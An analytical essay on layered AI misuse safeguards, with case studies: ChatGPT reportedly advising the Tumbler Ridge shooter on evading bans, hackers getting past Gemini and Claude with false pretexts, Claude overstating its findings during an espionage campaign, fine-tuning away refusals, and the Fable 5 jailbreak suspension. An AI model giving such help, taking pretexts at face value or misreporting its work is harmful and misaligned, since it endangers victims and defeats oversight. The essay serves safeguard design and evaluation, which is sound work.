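The ban did not end the shooter's use of ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), an investigation for the magazine Mother Jones, published some of the conversations. They reportedly include advice from ChatGPT on how to avoid another ban (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026). *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarizes a later media report alleging that the chatbot also joined in graphic violent fantasies and gave advice about weapons accessories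 in the months before the attack. Canada's government responded that the conversations raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

If those reports are right, the detector worked and the rest of the system failed. The share of attacks that detection prevents is roughly

chance of detection × chance that someone acts × chance that the action works

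Suppose a company detects 90% of would-be attackers and bans all of them, but only one in ten gives up after a ban. The company then prevents 9% of attacks. Raising the detection rate to 99% would increase this to 9.9%, while a response that stopped half of the attackers detected would increase it to 45% at the original detection rate. A company that reports only its detection rate leaves out the two numbers that mattered most in this case.

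A ban can make detection less useful, because a new account lacks the flagged account's history and the company may have to identify the same person again. The company might have learned more by restricting the flagged account and continuing to watch it, but letting a potentially violent person keep talking to its chatbot is also risky.

Reporting every flagged account to the police would not solve the problem. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and two of the account owners would go on to attack someone. Reporting them all would lead to 5,000 police inquiries for each attacker, most of them into people who write horror stories, play violent games or were briefly angry. If human reviewers narrowed the list to 100 accounts that included one of the attackers, the police would make 100 inquiries to find that person, but the company would fail to report the other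 attacker.

OpenAI's published rule in August 2025 was to consider telling the police when reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Requiring an imminent threat limits false alarms but excludes someone who spends months working up to an attack. The company said at the time that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. That policy is defensible, since a visit from armed officers can endanger a suicidal person, but it left few ways to respond to hundreds of flags like Adam Raine's. Since September 2025, ChatGPT has had parental controls that can notify parents of safety concerns. In February 2026, OpenAI said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact who could be notified when they might need support.

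In another lawsuit, a woman is suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defense that it had no way of knowing about the plan and no legal obligation to warn anyone. That defense is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge because OpenAI had flagged the account. If courts held companies responsible only for dangers they had noticed, a company could reduce its legal risk by looking less carefully.

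### Spies and criminals

Some organized groups got past safeguards in much the same way as these individuals. Google's *AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025 describes a hacker linked to China who had broken into a computer system and asked Gemini for help with it. Gemini declined, but it helped after the hacker gave a harmless reason for the question. The hacker then reused that reason for later requests.

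Adam Raine did almost the same thing. How hard a person tries to get past a safeguard is therefore a poor guide to whether they are dangerous to others or in danger themselves. A skilled attacker has no reason to invent a sophisticated jailbreak if a single sentence gets past the safeguard.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much larger operation, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a small number of them.

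The hackers were skilled enough to build a system that let Claude carry out most of an intrusion by itself, with a person stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per target. Getting Claude to cooperate was apparently easier, because they did it by giving a false account of who they were and why they wanted the work done. A table with one column for effort would not show that the operation took sustained effort but the pretext did not.

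Refusal training appears to have delayed the group very little, though Anthropic does not say how often Claude refused. Monitoring was more effective, eventually detecting the hackers through their sustained activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, notified the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. By then the group had already broken into some of its targets. Nobody outside the group knows whether it stopped or continued with another model.

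Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work. If human labor limited the group, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. The group relied mostly on standard hacking tools, so Claude seems to have added speed and scale more than new methods.

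OpenAI similarly concluded in its October 2025 threat report that the groups it had caught were using AI to speed up old methods, and had not gained new kinds of attack from its models. This is only partly reassuring, since someone who can send ten times as many fraudulent messages may find ten times as many victims with the same methods.

A model can help people with little skill do things they could not do alone, as well as work faster. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a criminal based in Britain who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that he could not have written or repaired the important parts without Claude. If that judgment is right, e was close to 1 for his customers' attacks, except where they would have bought a rival's product. Novices in the laboratory trial, by contrast, got little measurable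 benefit. The difference may be that software can be tested and corrected on the same computer a person uses to run the chatbot.

Developers have the least influence over misuse of models that others can run. Google's November report also covers malware that a Russian military hacking group used against Ukraine. While running on a victim's computer, the malware requested instructions from an openly available model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The model was hosted elsewhere, so Alibaba had no account to ban. A stronger safeguard on ChatGPT or Claude would not have prevented this attack, and it might make open models more attractive to other groups.

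For *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google examined about 200 incidents reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. Most involved capabilities that required minimal technical skill, such as imitating a person's face or voice, and relatively few involved an attack on the AI system itself. The models of that period were much weaker, so the incidents are weak evidence of what a current agent could do for a hacker. But they make it less surprising that so many later cases needed only a sentence of deception or none.

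### Why the cases can't be turned into rates

Every case in the table is a failure, because when a safeguard stops someone, there is no lawsuit and seldom any news coverage. Suppose 1,000 people seek help with an attack and safeguards stop 500. If better safeguards stopped 990, journalists would have fewer cases to write about, but each one would look just as bad. We can learn how safeguards fail from these cases, but we can't use them to calculate b.

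The same problem affects the benefits, because a person who felt suicidal, talked to ChatGPT and called a friend has no reason to go to court. We also can't infer from the number of deaths alone that the chatbot caused them. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, around 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide every year even if it had no effect, and some of them would have confided in it. The damaging evidence in *Raine* and *Shamblin* is what the chatbot wrote, which is far more informative than the fact that the person was using it.

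The series is also distorted in the other direction because some cases may go undetected. Adam Raine's parents learned about his conversations only because they searched his devices after his death, and other families may never look. Threat reports can include only the groups that a company caught, which may be less careful than the ones it missed. The espionage campaign was easy to notice because it was so large. A spy who asks a chatbot three well-disguised questions a week might never appear in a report, so easy pretexts may seem to work so well partly because people who use better ones are harder to find.

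The number of lawsuits can overstate the amount of independent evidence. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated their actions, shared the same lawyers and used large identical passages. Treating the suits as eight new sources would therefore count much of the same evidence eight times. The three suits that Tech Justice Law filed that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old, concern different people, but the firm also represents the Raines and presumably looks for cases that support a similar argument.

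Nearly all of these lawsuits concern ChatGPT. Its safeguards may be worse, but it also has an enormous number of users, and lawyers who have studied one company's documents have a reason to sue it again. Without knowing how many vulnerable people use each chatbot, we can't tell from the lawsuits which one is safest.

Each source also has a stake in its own account. Plaintiffs' lawyers choose the worst messages, while OpenAI emphasizes the referrals and Adam's earlier history. Anthropic's espionage report makes its monitoring look effective and its model look powerful, which is good for business, and security researchers complained that it lacked the technical details they would need to check it. But Anthropic also disclosed that its own product had helped a foreign government break into organizations, which does not obviously help its business. A company's admission against its own interest,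 such as OpenAI's about long conversations, deserves more weight than a claim that makes it look good. Full transcripts would be better evidence than either, and the court in the Raine case has them.

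## How to count several imperfect layers together

In the Chinese espionage campaign, Claude's refusal training barely slowed the hackers, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually caught them. Developers rely on this kind of **defense in depth**, the use of several imperfect safeguards together so that one can catch what another misses. The combination usually gives much less protection than multiplying their individual failure rates would suggest.

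Suppose a company has three layers: refusal training, a filter on the model's answers, and a monitor that can stop a conversation. Each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack gets past all three 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that all three share. One attack in 100 then defeats every layer at once, and each layer separately misses another 9%. The share of attacks that get through is about

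0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ ≈ 1.07%

That is about eleven times as many, although each layer still misses exactly 10% and would look no worse when tested alone.

Adding more layers of the same kind hardly helps. A fourth would lower the combined failure rate only from 1.07% to 1.01%, and further layers could never bring it below 1%. Halving the shared part of the failures would lower it to 0.59%. Once a company has two or three layers, it may therefore gain more by making them fail on different attacks than by adding another.

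### Common-cause failure

A **common-cause failure** is one weakness or attack that defeats several safeguards at once. The idea comes largely from the nuclear industry, where engineers needed to know how often backups would fail along with the equipment they backed up. Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974) introduced what engineers now call the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed fraction, β, of each component's failures also affects all the others. The calculation above uses β = 0.1. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, an American government study of reactor safety gave the first guideline on modeling such failures in 1975.

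That same year, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. It burned electrical cables serving many of the plant's safety systems, including some meant to back each other up. Zio (2025) uses the fire as an example in a lecture on dependent failures, and warns that analysts who leave out such failures will grossly underestimate risk.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats components as likely to fail together if they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The layers around a chatbot often have all of these in common. One company builds them, sometimes from related language models, trains them to enforce the same written policy, and updates them with attacks found by the same red team. If the policy overlooks a dangerous subject, every layer may allow it. If a user lies convincingly about their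 job, the model, the filter and a human reviewer all have no other information to check the claim against. The NRC also warns that analysts can overestimate common-cause failure, so a company should measure how often its layers fail together rather than assume the worst.

Layers can fail together even without a shared fault, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose a tenth of attacks are well disguised, and each of three layers misses 91% of those and 1% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the layers fail independently within each kind of attack, about 7.5% of all attacks will get past all three, which is 75 times the 0.1% found by multiplying the overall miss rates. Attackers who learn which disguises work will use them more often, so the share that gets through will rise.

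### Why a less reliable layer can be worth more

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Ten such methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures coincided perfectly.

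Dung and Mai rated seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a model that only pretends to accept its training. Three popular methods, which train a model with feedback from people, another AI system or a weaker supervisor, all had the same five weaknesses. Two less similar methods, having AI systems debate in front of a human judge and altering a model's internal representations, had only one clear weakness in common.

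These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the methods are meant mainly to keep a model from causing harm by itself, not to stop people from misusing it. The same reasoning applies to misuse, though. Suppose a company's filter misses 10 of every 100 attacks, and the company can add one of two new filters. The first misses only 5 attacks, but all 5 are among the 10 that already get through. The second misses 20, but its failures are unrelated to the existing filter's, so it misses only 2 of those 10. Adding the second filter therefore leaves 2 successful attacks rather than 5, even though it misses four times as many attacks by itself.

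Layers that fail on different attacks may also wrongly block different legitimate requests. If three layers each block 1% of legitimate requests, together they block 1% if they all block the same requests and 3% if they never overlap. A company that makes its layers more independent may therefore stop more attacks but also block more legitimate requests, such as those from biology students.

### How OpenAI arranges its layers

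OpenAI tries to keep its layers from failing together. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and offline measures "to decorrelate our safeguards". The layers also use different evidence: the model's internal activity, the text itself and the user's behavior over time.

Those differences should help, but layers trained separately can still fail on the same attacks if their training data share the same flaws. A more direct check is to measure what share of the attacks that get past the refusals also get past the filter. In the three-layer example, that share would be 10% if the two layers were independent, and about 18% with the shared tenth. The card scores refusals and monitoring separately, so it doesn't show this overlap. OpenAI's red-teaming is more informative here because the red-teamers attacked the model together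 with its safeguards.

A component that checks only what another has flagged doesn't add a layer, because both must flag a dangerous conversation for it to be caught. OpenAI's reasoning monitor, for example, looks at a conversation only after a fast classifier has flagged it. If the fast classifier missed 5% of dangerous conversations and the monitor missed 10% of those it received, the pair would miss 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5%, not the 0.5% you would get by multiplying the two miss rates. The fast classifier saves computation and reduces false alarms, but it can't catch anything that the monitor would miss. OpenAI reduces misses at the first stage by using several fast classifiers and passing a conversation on if any of them flags it.

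Special access for trusted users can also make several layers fail together. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue program relaxes the rules for vetted security professionals. In a test of writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a software flaw, Astra completed 92% of tasks with this access and 2.4% without it. Someone who steals a vetted account could therefore get past much of the refusal training and filtering without a jailbreak.

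OpenAI plans for the possibility that trusted accounts will be stolen. It requires individual members to turn on stronger account security, and it keeps monitoring in place. The access is also limited. In a broader test, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of arbitrary cyber requests, even with Daybreak Blue.

A jailbreak can also defeat several layers. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated way to find universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

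### Repeated attempts, bans and new accounts

If 1% of attempts get past all the layers and nothing stops the attacker from trying again, success is eventually certain and takes 100 attempts on average. Now suppose each failure carries a 20% chance of a lasting ban. The chance that an account succeeds before the company bans it is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8%

An account lasts about five attempts on average. But an attacker with ten fresh accounts succeeds about 39% of the time, and one who can keep opening accounts needs about 21 on average to succeed. If each account costs $5 in money and effort, the average total is roughly $100. If an identity check raises the cost per account to $500, the total is more than $10,000. The value of a ban therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to open another account.

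Bans and refusals strengthen each other. Either halving the success rate per attempt or doubling the ban rate lowers an account's chance of success to about 2.5%. But the two can fail together, because an attack that the filter doesn't recognize may not count toward a ban. The attacker then gets many more than five attempts.

A 20% ban rate would also be harsh on legitimate users. A biologist who ran into five false refusals would have a 67% chance of losing the account. OpenAI's more gradual enforcement avoids some of this, for instance by asking a user to apply for trusted access. It also makes the layers usefully dependent on each other, because when monitoring marks an account as risky, OpenAI can have Astra refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from that account.

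Enforcement is harder when many people reach the model through one customer's app. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier to each person's requests, so it can act against one attacker without cutting off everyone else. If a customer doesn't do this, OpenAI may have to choose between tolerating the attacker and restricting the whole app.

### Projects that need several answers

A harmful project may need more than one answer from the model. If it needs five, and each has a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards, all five get through 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% of the time, assuming the failures are independent and the attacker gets one try at each. But if the 30% is the chance that an attacker has a universal jailbreak, all five get through 30% of the time.

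Even a few universal jailbreaks can make the first calculation wrong. If one attacker in ten has a universal jailbreak and the others get each answer 22% of the time, the average success rate for a single answer is still 30%, but about 10% of projects succeed, nearly all of them run by attackers with the jailbreak.

OpenAI expects refusals, blocks and bans to wear down novices in biology, but whether they do also depends on what an attacker loses with an account. Suppose the attacker can retry each of the five questions, again with a 20% chance of a ban after every failure. The project then takes about 17 attempts on average, 12 of them failures, and the attacker loses two or three accounts. If the attacker saves each answer before losing the account, the safeguards only inconvenience someone who would have had a 0.24% chance of success with one attempt per question.

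Losing an account may set an attacker back more when they need help with troubleshooting, because good advice depends on what they have already tried. But a patient attacker can keep notes and paste them into the next conversation.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI prioritizes jailbreaks that attackers can reuse widely, but it also tracks narrow failures that unlock an important step toward severe harm. It plans for users who split a harmful project into harmless-looking steps across sessions, accounts and products. The model may be correct to answer each request, so multiplying refusal rates can't measure this danger.

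### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A **safety case** is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model can't give dangerous help, while a control case is an argument that safeguards will keep attackers from getting it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out a control case for a hypothetical AI assistant.

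1. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that represents what a novice attacker would need to ask.
2. Members of a red team try to get those requests answered. The developer records how many each person has fulfilled after a given number of hours, with partial credit for partly useful answers.
3. The developer tests bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for jailbreaks. Red-teamers keep their accounts but learn when they would have lost them, and the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one. A second team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.
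4. A mathematical model converts the total delay into an estimate of risk.

In the fourth step, safeguards reduce risk because people give up. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) the extra days needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker who has spent r/Q + E(r) days with the protected assistant is as likely to succeed as one who has spent r/Q days with the unprotected one. They average the chance of success over the amounts of time that different attackers will spend, then multiply it by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success. Subtracting the risk in a world without the assistant gives the risk that the assistant adds. (Their printed formula for that world uses the success rates for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

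Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Fifty novices a year attempt an attack, and one in ten would succeed given enough time. They are willing to spend four months on average, and they give up at a steady rate.

| Situation | Months of work needed | Novices who last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20 | 0.7% | 0.03 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 6 | 22% | 1.12 |
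| Assistant with safeguards | 16 | 1.8% | 0.09 |

The safeguards remove about 95% of the risk that the assistant would otherwise add, even though everyone who keeps trying eventually gets past them. But this estimate depends heavily on how patient attackers are, which is very hard to measure. If they are willing to spend eight months on average rather than four, the remaining added risk is nearly five times as high.

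For a layered system, the big advantage of this method over multiplying miss rates is that the developer doesn't have to guess how much the layers' failures overlap. The red team attacks the refusals and filters together, so if one trick defeats both, the measured time is short.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, because novices still need time to finish their projects. A developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month would therefore act in time. A month would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. They also think the case is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause great harm, or when there are too many routes to harm for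 one set of requests to represent.

They acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false but think developers can make them all cautious. For example, the model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, but an assistant that makes attacks easier might tempt more people to try. A developer could raise the assumed number to allow for this. However, a developer that makes every assumption very cautious may reject a safe release.

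### How much credit each layer deserves

Suppose refusals alone would stop 900 of 1,000 attacks, filters alone would also stop 900, and both would stop 850 of the same attacks. Together the two layers would stop 950. Removing either one would let through only 50 more attacks, because the other would still stop the 850 they share, so the 900 that each layer stops alone overstates what it adds to the other.

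When a company decides whether to keep or change a layer, it should credit that layer with the increase in harm from removing it from the stack the company actually uses. These credits usually don't add up to the value of the whole stack. In the example, the credits are 50 and 50, but 950 more attacks would get through if the company dropped both layers. Removing likely combinations is therefore worth testing too, especially if two layers depend on the same software and could fail at the same time.

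The attackers in a removal test should be free to change their methods. A company could save money by replaying old attacks against the reduced stack, but the attackers wrote those prompts to get past all the layers. Once the filter is gone, much simpler requests that nobody recorded might succeed, so the replay could underestimate the harm the filter was preventing.

The company should also report each layer's credit separately for each group of users. The next table shows how many units of expected harm return when the company removes only one of three layers. It uses the group sizes and severities from the earlier worked example, with invented failure rates for the layers.

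| Layer removed | Vulnerable users | Casual misusers | Determined attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 7 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Filters | 1 | 3 | 25 | 29 |
| Account bans | 0 | 0.2 | 20 | 20.2 |

Refusal training has the lowest total but prevents the most harm to vulnerable users. A company that looked only at the totals might neglect it and spend the money on bans, which prevent no harm to those users in this example. The totals also depend on how severe a successful attack is. If its severity is 1,000 rather than 100,000, refusal training is worth about 9 units, filters about 4 and bans 0.4. The company should then subtract the harm from each layer's false refusals, again for each group, because a ban that cuts off a person in crisis could make the value of bans negative for vulnerable users.

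Companies need to test the whole stack as well as each layer. A whole-stack test measures shared failures directly, and it needn't be huge. In the opening example, about 1 attack in 1,000 would succeed if the three layers failed independently, and about 11 in 1,000 if they shared a tenth of their failures. A thousand attempts would usually be enough to tell these two cases apart, as long as they didn't just repeat a few prompts.

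A good result for the whole stack can hide a weak layer. SecureBio found that an early Astra variant depended almost entirely on its biology classifiers when users asked for help evading screening. If those classifiers had failed after release, little else would have stopped such requests.

The stack can also vary between products from the same company. For instance, OpenAI monitors for unauthorized actions by Astra itself, but can't automatically pause some conversations that arrive through the developer interface, because those requests have no lasting identifier. A test of ChatGPT wouldn't reveal that gap.

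### When anyone can download the model

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), filters and account bans no longer apply, because they are part of the company's service and not the model. Refusal training remains, but an attacker can undo it with a little more training, called fine-tuning. The attacker is in effect running the evaluator's removal test, and can then use the model without that safeguard.

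An open-weight model can keep much of its good default behavior while offering almost no resistance to a determined attacker, because people who use the model as published still benefit from its refusal training.

Developers can make a dangerous ability harder to restore by leaving the relevant material out of the model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out information about biological threats. They report that the filtered models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text). The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, says filtering can be more than ten times as effective against fine-tuning as defenses added after training.

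The "ten times as effective" figure is a comparison with very weak defenses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering in O'Brien's study for less than $100.

Their own study, conducted with researchers from the UK institute, tested filtering on models that learn patterns in proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124. The effect varied widely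 between virus families, and retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. The same calculation gives about $15 for the next largest model, which has 650 million parameters. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. That is possible, but they trained each model only once and tested only one type of model. They also measured how well the models handled viral proteins in general, not whether anyone could use them to cause harm.

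The $79 doesn't include the work of finding the data or the skill needed for the fine-tuning. Finding the data is fairly easy for proteins because most of it is public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes data filtering as a way to slow or deter adversaries rather than block them, and notes that reversing it has historically taken time and skill. If a coding agent can do most of that work, filtering will deter fewer people.

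Even $79 overstates the obstacle, because only one person has to pay it. That person can post the altered model online, where everyone else can download it for free. The developer can't fix this the way a company can fix a leaked jailbreak on its own service.

Filtering would be more valuable if the missing data were also hard to get. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model did worse mainly on those families, so it apparently couldn't compensate by learning from related viruses. An attacker would need sequences from the missing families. Restricting access to such data could therefore add a layer that still works after the weights are released, though it comes too late for the many sequences already public.

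## How developers, evaluators and governments weigh the two measures

Companies and governments seldom publish how much weight they give to everyday harm and to the worst an attacker could obtain. Their decisions are better evidence of those weights, because suspending a model or blocking a whole subject leaves somebody worse off. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its newest models three days after their release because of a US government order, apparently prompted by one narrow jailbreak.

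### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. It released Fable 5 to the public with refusal training, classifiers and monitoring. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. Government, private and internal teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

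Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that showed how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of June 11, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning.

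On the afternoon of June 12, the government imposed export controls, which restrict who may receive a sensitive technology. The order barred every foreign national from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Officials gave several reasons for the export controls. One told Axios that other companies' models did not threaten national security because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials believed the workaround had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. It also quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response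 more than the jailbreak. David Sacks, the administration's former AI and crypto czar, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request and that they imposed the controls reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call had included no details, only a demand to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

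Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the demonstration it had seen involved a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask.

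If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. The government could still reasonably have worried about what else might get through, because a minor bypass found within three days is some evidence of a serious hole elsewhere. The strength of that evidence depends on how often sound safeguards also suffer minor bypasses. Suppose officials had put the chance of a serious hole at 10% before the release, and safeguards with such a hole would show a minor bypass within three days 90% of the time. The report of a bypass would then raise the chance of a serious hole to about 17% if sound safeguards would show one that quickly half the time, and to 50% if they would do so 10% of the time.

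Even a 50% chance of a serious hole might not justify withdrawing the model, since withdrawal also has a cost. Suppose losing Fable 5 cost its users $10 million a day for 18 days, or $180 million in all, and the feared cyberattack would do $10 billion of damage. The suspension would be worthwhile only if it made that attack at least 1.8 percentage points less likely. Nobody has published such an estimate for the real case. The users who lost access also included security teams that needed the model to find flaws in their own systems, so the suspension might have made attacks slightly more likely.

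The government may have been weighing more than the jailbreak. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Several of Fox Business' sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. The order restricting access would also bar a hospital in Canada but not a criminal in Ohio, which makes more sense as a response to foreign espionage than to a jailbreak. The case therefore shows that a government can give one narrow jailbreak enormous weight, but not that it would do so for a company it trusted more.

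Other systems with worse jailbreaks stayed in use. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol was still OpenAI's flagship in August. The American official's capability bar might explain the difference, because a universal jailbreak of a weaker model can do less damage than a narrow jailbreak of a stronger one. But if that was the standard, officials needed to compare what each jailbreak let an attacker do, the comparison Anthropic was asking for.

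### What the repair cost

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30 after a review. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly.

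Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Like any score on a fixed set of attacks, the 99% is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop an attacker who changes the method.

The repair also makes the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. If it wrongly blocked one additional request in 1,000, and programmers made 10 million harmless requests a day, that would add 10,000 interruptions a day. Each would be fairly minor, because Fable 5 passes a blocked request to the older Opus 4.8 instead of leaving the user with nothing. But by Anthropic's own account, the blocked technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so even minor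 interruptions are hard to justify by the harm prevented. The repair makes more sense as a way to get the model back, or as protection against more dangerous variants that nobody had found yet.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department considered the original safeguards among the best available and also believed that the model they protected should not be available to foreigners. These views are compatible, because a safeguard can be excellent by the industry's standards and still not be good enough for the most dangerous model.

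### The safety margin

Anthropic draws the line for its classifiers well inside harmless territory, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls the harmless requests it knowingly blocks a **safety margin**. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published the categories it uses for cybersecurity:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
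| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until better identity checks exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities | Allow |

Most of the margin is in the low-risk category. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and conceded in its launch announcement that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

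The safety margin also affects how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but that answer falls within the safety margin or only slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classifies as minor all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June.

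A larger margin should produce more jailbreak reports, because the safeguards block more harmless answers that people can still extract. If a company doubles its margin and changes nothing else, researchers may find twice as many minor jailbreaks even though attackers have a harder time reaching anything dangerous. Anyone who judges safety by counting jailbreaks would conclude that the model had become less safe. This favors Anthropic's side of the June dispute, since it means sound safeguards with a wide margin will often have minor bypasses.

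Amazon's finding doesn't fit the minor category perfectly, though. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block, and the model wrote one exploit demonstration. The company's statement on June 12 mentioned only the vulnerabilities. The exploit demonstration looks like a narrow harmful jailbreak if judged by the kind of request, but it was trivial if judged by what an attacker gained, since a much weaker model could write the same code. A company that can choose between these two tests after seeing the result can usually call a jailbreak minor.

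Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a margin wide enough to block almost all biology questions, because misuse could be catastrophic and the line between medicine and weapons is hard to draw. The alternative was to hold back the entire model for weeks or months while the classifiers improved. This kind of worst-case reasoning is easier to defend when it is applied to one subject than to a whole model.

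The classifier also switched harmless users to a less capable model, for example when they wanted help understanding a blood test. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to Opus 5.

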